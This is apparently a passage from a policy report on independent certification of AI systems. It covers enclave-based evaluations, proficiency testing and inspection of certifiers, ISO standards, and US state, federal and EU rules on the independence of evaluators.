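In the DeepMind pilot, Google supplied the model, the cloud, some code that outsiders could not read, and the service that verified the attestation. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. One of them, Trask, also lists OpenMined, which names Google among PySyft's early funders. However, the evaluators used prompts that Google had never seen, and AVERI graded the answers to its own prompts, which gave it more control over the method than many outside evaluators have.

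Google's ownership of the machine matters less than one might expect, because the whole purpose of an enclave is to protect data from the machine's owner. The protection holds as long as the owner and the chip maker don't work together against the user. If the laboratory checks Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures for itself, it hardly matters whose building the machine is in. (Amazon is both the cloud provider and the hardware maker in the Cambridge prototype, so there a reader has to trust one company twice.)

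Google's control of the attestation is a more serious weakness. In principle, Google could have vouched for an enclave running different code, such as a program that copied the prompts. There is no sign that it did, and it would probably not have published the weakness if it had wanted to cheat. Still, the pilot protected AVERI well against an accidental leak but much less well against a developer determined to deceive it. A certifier whose readers include the developer's rivals also needs protection against deliberate deception.

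Trask and colleagues' design already provides most of the remedy, because each side verifies the chip makers' signatures without relying on the other or on a central service. The certifier should also start the enclave and pay for it. The only special power that whoever starts the enclave gains is the ability to switch it off, but a developer could use this to end a test it expected to go badly and blame a fault. If the developer must host the test, the certifier should register the run beforehand and report any interruption.

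NIST's new evaluation programme avoids most of these problems because NIST supplies both the sealed test environment and the blind data, and developers volunteer their models. A private certifier could do nearly the same by renting an enclave from a cloud company that neither builds nor sells a competing model. For the largest developers, that condition rules out most of the big cloud companies. Google, for example, would have to send Gemini's weights outside its own data centres, where a single flaw in another company's chips could expose them.

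## Licensing and supervising certifiers

Even a test in a sealed processor depends on the people who chose the texts, read the code and wrote the certificate. A school deciding whether to buy Detector D can't check their work, so someone with more time and better access has to check the certifier for the school.

The school then has to trust the accreditor instead. Accreditors in different countries assess one another under international agreements, and courts and legislatures can overrule public ones, but no chain of checks ends with a body that nobody needs to trust. In practice the chain can stop once a bad certificate is likely to cost the certifier more than it gained by issuing it. Supervisors have four main ways to bring that about:

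- Accreditation or licensing: before the certifier starts work, a higher body examines its skills, staff and ties.
- Proficiency tests: the certifier measures something whose true value the supervisor already knows.
- Inspection: the supervisor reads the files behind certificates that the certifier has already issued.
- Liability and loss of licence: the certifier pays damages for bad work, or can no longer do it.

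Accreditation alone is weak, because a certifier can have excellent written procedures and ignore them. Kalkar and colleagues want licences to cover defined kinds of work, so that a licence to assess AI tutors would not cover cyberattack tools. The licensing body does not have to be part of a government. Their example is ABET, a nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees using published criteria, regular reassessment and formal appeals. The licensing body should not evaluate AI systems itself, because that would create conflicts of interest.

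### Tests with known answers

Suppose an accreditor builds a simple detector that flags 884 of 1,000 machine-written essays and crashes on 50. It sends the same detector and essays to ten laboratories, and the scoring plan counts crashes as misses. A laboratory that reports a detection rate of 93% instead of 88.4% has left the crashes out of the total.

If each laboratory draws its own 1,000 essays from a large pool, their results will also differ by luck. The accreditor can allow for this with a z-score:

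z = (laboratory's result − true value) / expected standard deviation

If the detector catches 90% of the whole pool, the expected standard deviation of laboratories' results is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A laboratory that reports 93% has a z-score of about 3.2. By the usual convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score below −3 or above 3 is a failure. A competent laboratory would fail by chance about once in 370 tests.

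Forensic laboratories already take tests like these, and the standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisations that run them. Kalkar and colleagues propose the same for AI evaluators, with some tests hidden among ordinary jobs. A laboratory that knows it is being tested can assign its best people and check everything twice. A hidden test could also check a laboratory's independence. For example, the accreditor could pose as a developer, hint at repeat business and ask the laboratory to drop some badly formatted essays.

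Such a test is harder to write for an audit of a company's safety controls, because nobody knows the true answer. The accreditor can still plant faults in the files of an invented company, such as a safety report based on tests of an older model, and count how many auditors notice. Some files should contain too little evidence for any conclusion, since a good evaluator has to recognise that too. This is still a proposal. According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

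### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed US companies, has the most developed system for inspecting finished work:

1. Audit firms register with the PCAOB before they audit a listed company.
2. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years.
3. Inspectors choose some finished audits, mostly those with a higher risk of error and a few at random, and read the working papers for the difficult parts.
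4. They ask whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion on the day it signed.
5. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits. Its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes them within a year.

The PCAOB's staff reported that firms lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% of those inspected in 2024. For the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. An auditor can approve correct accounts on thin evidence, and inspectors focus on audits likely to have problems, so these rates don't measure how many companies' accounts are wrong. They are still high for a profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections. AI evaluators have neither, so a supervisor should expect to find many faults at first.

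Firms can also cheat an inspection. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and some of them altered the working papers before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws*, an article in a legal journal, describes confidence in audit quality as still worsening and mentions a change of leadership at the PCAOB at the start of 2026. AI certifiers could make their records much harder to alter before an inspection by signing and timestamping them when they finish a test.

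Kalkar and colleagues adapt the PCAOB's system to IVOs. The supervisor would inspect some evaluations at random, along with those that had serious consequences or drew credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections, or declare it materially deficient. An IVO whose evidence didn't support its conclusion would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense. An IVO with serious or repeated faults would get no new work while the supervisor reviewed its licence.

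The supervisor has to inspect a fairly large share of the work. Suppose a certifier issues 40 certificates a year and 4 of them are bad. If the supervisor picks 8 at random, it has a 61% chance of including at least one bad certificate. If it picks 16, the chance is 88%. With a sample of 8, each bad certificate has a 20% chance of being picked, and if inspectors notice half of the faults in the files they read, its chance of detection is 10%. At that rate, a certifier that would lose $20 million if caught has an expected loss of $2 million, which equals the value of keeping a $2 million client.

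### Certifying a company's procedures or its product

A developer can truthfully advertise D as the product of a "certified" company even if nobody outside the company has ever tested D. Different standards apply to the bodies that issue different statements:

| Standard | Applies to | A statement it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | D caught 930 of these 1,000 essays |
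| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | D meets the requirement to catch at least 90% on this test |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that verify claims | The developer's claim of 93% is true |
| ISO/IEC 42006, used with ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | The developer's procedures for managing AI meet ISO/IEC 42001 |

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to run its work. An auditor who checks one against ISO/IEC 42001 might ask whether the developer assesses risks before each release, records complaints and assigns someone to handle them. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifying body to use auditors who understand AI as well as management systems. A company with good routines is more likely to find D's faults. But it could follow every routine and still sell a detector that catches 60% of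 machine-written essays, and its certificate would remain valid because it applies to the routines.

ISO/IEC 17065 is more useful for a product like D. It bars the certifying body from designing, making or selling the products it certifies, or advising its clients on them. The body must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, and someone who took no part in the evaluation must decide whether to certify. The body also needs insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. But the standard doesn't provide the test, so someone still has to decide whether 90% on these essays is the right requirement. Even an impartial body can apply an unsuitable requirement.

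### Illinois requires an audit

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first US law to require outside audits of AI developers. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists what the audit report must contain, such as the methods, the kinds of information reviewed, any conflicts of interest among the audit staff and the lead auditor's signature. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report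 within 30 days. Such an audit could find that a company ran every test it promised, but it would not certify the test scores.

Under Illinois's AI safety law, no agency approves the auditors. They need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. They must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Financial auditing has a detailed body of such standards but AI safety does not yet, so a developer and its auditor will have a lot of freedom in 2028 to decide what counts as a proper audit. Latham & Watkins expects few suitable candidates, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

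### California licenses and registers auditors

California took the opposite approach, passing two laws about auditors in September 2026 without requiring any developer to hire one. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a system for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. Each applicant can propose its own benchmarks and methods, so two designated IVOs could test the same system differently (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and these must consider conflicts of interest, misleading reports and security lapses. Each IVO will report every year on its methods and changes in its funding.

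AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors can sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which is one that assesses controls an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measured an AI system's accuracy for a school would probably not have to register. Auditors give the state agency their qualifications and procedures, but the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) does not require them to pass an exam, and the state has to say on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must also print their registration number on all their advertising, so customers will see an official number there but may never visit the website with the disclaimer.

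Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, starts a pilot with up to five approved independent verification organisations (IVOs). Companies can volunteer to have an AI system assessed against risk standards that the state sets. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would let the attorney general revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete.

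### What the laws require of independence

The European row in this table covers evaluations that the European Commission carries out itself:

| Law | Who must be assessed | Who designates the assessor | Test of independence | Penalty for failing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Neither party has a financial interest in the other; pay doesn't depend on the result | The developer can be fined up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
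| California SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | No operational or management dependence; conflicts identified and managed; pay doesn't depend on the result | Suspension or loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | The same agency keeps the register | No tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence; no auditing of one's own work | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
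| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody; companies can volunteer | Department of Consumer Protection | Must be expert-led; Kalkar and colleagues list no further test | None listed by Kalkar and colleagues |
| EU AI Act, draft rules of March 2026 | General-purpose models that the Commission chooses to evaluate | European Commission | Shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and contracts in the past 12 months, "taken into account" | No duty to remove the expert |

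The laws in the first three rows all let the assessed company pay its assessor, and none expressly bars an assessor owned by a rival. The Illinois rule concerns only the auditor and the developer that hires it, so a company part-owned by Anthropic could audit OpenAI. AB 1405 would be more likely to apply here, because it covers any "other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. The same clause could cover Accenture's joint business with Anthropic. But the agency or a court would have to decide what meets that standard, which makes the clause harder to apply than the Illinois rule on financial interests.

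AB 1405 has the most detailed rules for individual auditors. An auditor can't discuss a job with the company during the audit, or audit work they were materially responsible for as its employee in the past 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped that rule, so an auditor can give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's, and complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board.

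### Europe's outside evaluators

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must assess and mitigate that risk. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, asks them to use qualified independent external evaluators. A developer can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer could therefore avoid outside evaluation if "qualified" is defined too narrowly, or hire an unskilled evaluator inclined to favor it if the definition is too loose.

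The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, proposed a definition of qualified independent external evaluators at a workshop with 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the subject, be skilled at evaluation and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office is also developing a system that scores evaluators on qualification and independence. Participants suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The report, published in October, gives the office's current views, which may change.

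Scores can reflect degrees of independence, but they can also hide a serious conflict of interest. If the office marked skill and independence out of 10 and averaged them, an evaluator with 9 for skill and 3 for independence would get 6, the same as one with 6 for each. The system would need a minimum score for each quality, so that high skill couldn't make up for a conflict such as owning shares in the developer.

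The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) compares the draft rules for these experts with stricter ones elsewhere in the EU. The medicines agency restricts experts who have worked for a drug company in the past three years, and the food safety agency asks experts to declare their interests from the past five years. The draft AI rules covered only the past 12 months, left out research funding and free computing, and did not require experts to declare conflicts of interest.

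Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, would let people move straight from a developer into evaluation until August 2028, because so few others can do the work. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude them. He also wants to ban evaluators from joining a developer for 12 months after an appointment, starting immediately. This is a good compromise because evaluations need former employees' knowledge, whereas the hope of a job at a developer only gives evaluators a reason to be lenient.

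### Federal proposals and liability

Two proposals in Congress would have the federal government license IVOs to check the largest models for catastrophic risks. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would put CAISI in charge of licensing and override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported in early December that none of the major federal proposals had become law, and that the revised FRONTIER AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

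The June draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a careless certifier would pay no damages. If damages make up $8 million of the $20 million that a lenient certifier stands to lose, immunity would reduce its potential loss to $12 million and raise the break-even chance of detection from 10% to about 17%. Inspectors would have to detect leniency more often to make up for the immunity. The case for immunity is that a single disaster could otherwise bankrupt a small evaluator, so only very large firms would dare to do the work. A cap on damages, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would address that problem and still make carelessness expensive.

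State laws also affect how much a certificate helps a developer in court. In California, an audit under the new standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Connecticut offers companies that pass verification "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A developer that expects this benefit has more reason to look for a lenient assessor, which makes it more important for the state to inspect assessors' work.

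### Whether to license before the methods are ready

Supporters of early licensing worry that if a state waits ten years, it might find that the companies' favourite evaluators have written the rules. Developers already choose their evaluators, including the auditors they promised in the White House accord, and set the terms of their work. Kalkar and colleagues warn that this makes evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal, and that evaluators and developers share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, backed both California bills together as a durable framework. At a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose work lets investors trust a company's figures.

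At the same hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". Citizen Portal reports that the Chamber's representative said AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a register without them "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will breed distrust". The Business Software Alliance (2025), a software trade group, also opposed the bill. Both groups represent businesses that might have to pay for or undergo audits, so they would probably have disliked the bill anyway.

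But people with less to gain share the concern. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. In a companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, it warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

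The two sides disagree less if a licence is limited to what the state can check. A state can already find out whether an evaluator has experts, keeps proper records, protects secrets and takes money from a rival. For many safety questions, it can't yet tell which test gives the right answer. Licensing only the evaluator's conduct is therefore justified now, but licensing a method should wait until someone has shown that the method works. Kalkar and colleagues propose roughly this approach, in which licensing would start with expertise and quality management and later require validated methods as they emerge.

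California's legislature made a similar change. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, an agency instead writes criteria for choosing the assessors. This avoids giving weak tests the state's authority, but the risk of capture remains because the working groups that advise the agency must include engineers from AI companies. Those companies must be competitors, and the groups must also include AI safety experts, which should reduce this risk, though competing companies could still all prefer easy criteria.

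### When the evidence is insufficient

If a developer withholds evidence, a certifier that can only pass or fail a system can't honestly pass it, but may have found nothing wrong with it either. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result. The evaluator would report separately what passed, what failed and what it couldn't assess, and an arbitrator could order the developer to hand over missing information. The evaluator would also have to disclose any question for which no reliable method existed.

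The finding is also useful when a developer has cooperated fully. Suppose D has to catch at least 90% of machine-written essays, and it catches 91 out of 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 95%, so the result doesn't show whether D meets the requirement. A certifier under pressure to decide would probably pass D. With a third option, the certifier can ask for more essays.

A developer that expects to fail could withhold its worst results, accept a finding of "insufficient evidence" and announce that it had completed an independent assessment. To prevent this, a licensing body should require the certifier to publish the finding and list what the developer refused to provide, and buyers should treat that finding the same as having no certificate. AB 1405 already requires an audit report to describe matters the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence or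 access. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require the company to show it to buyers.
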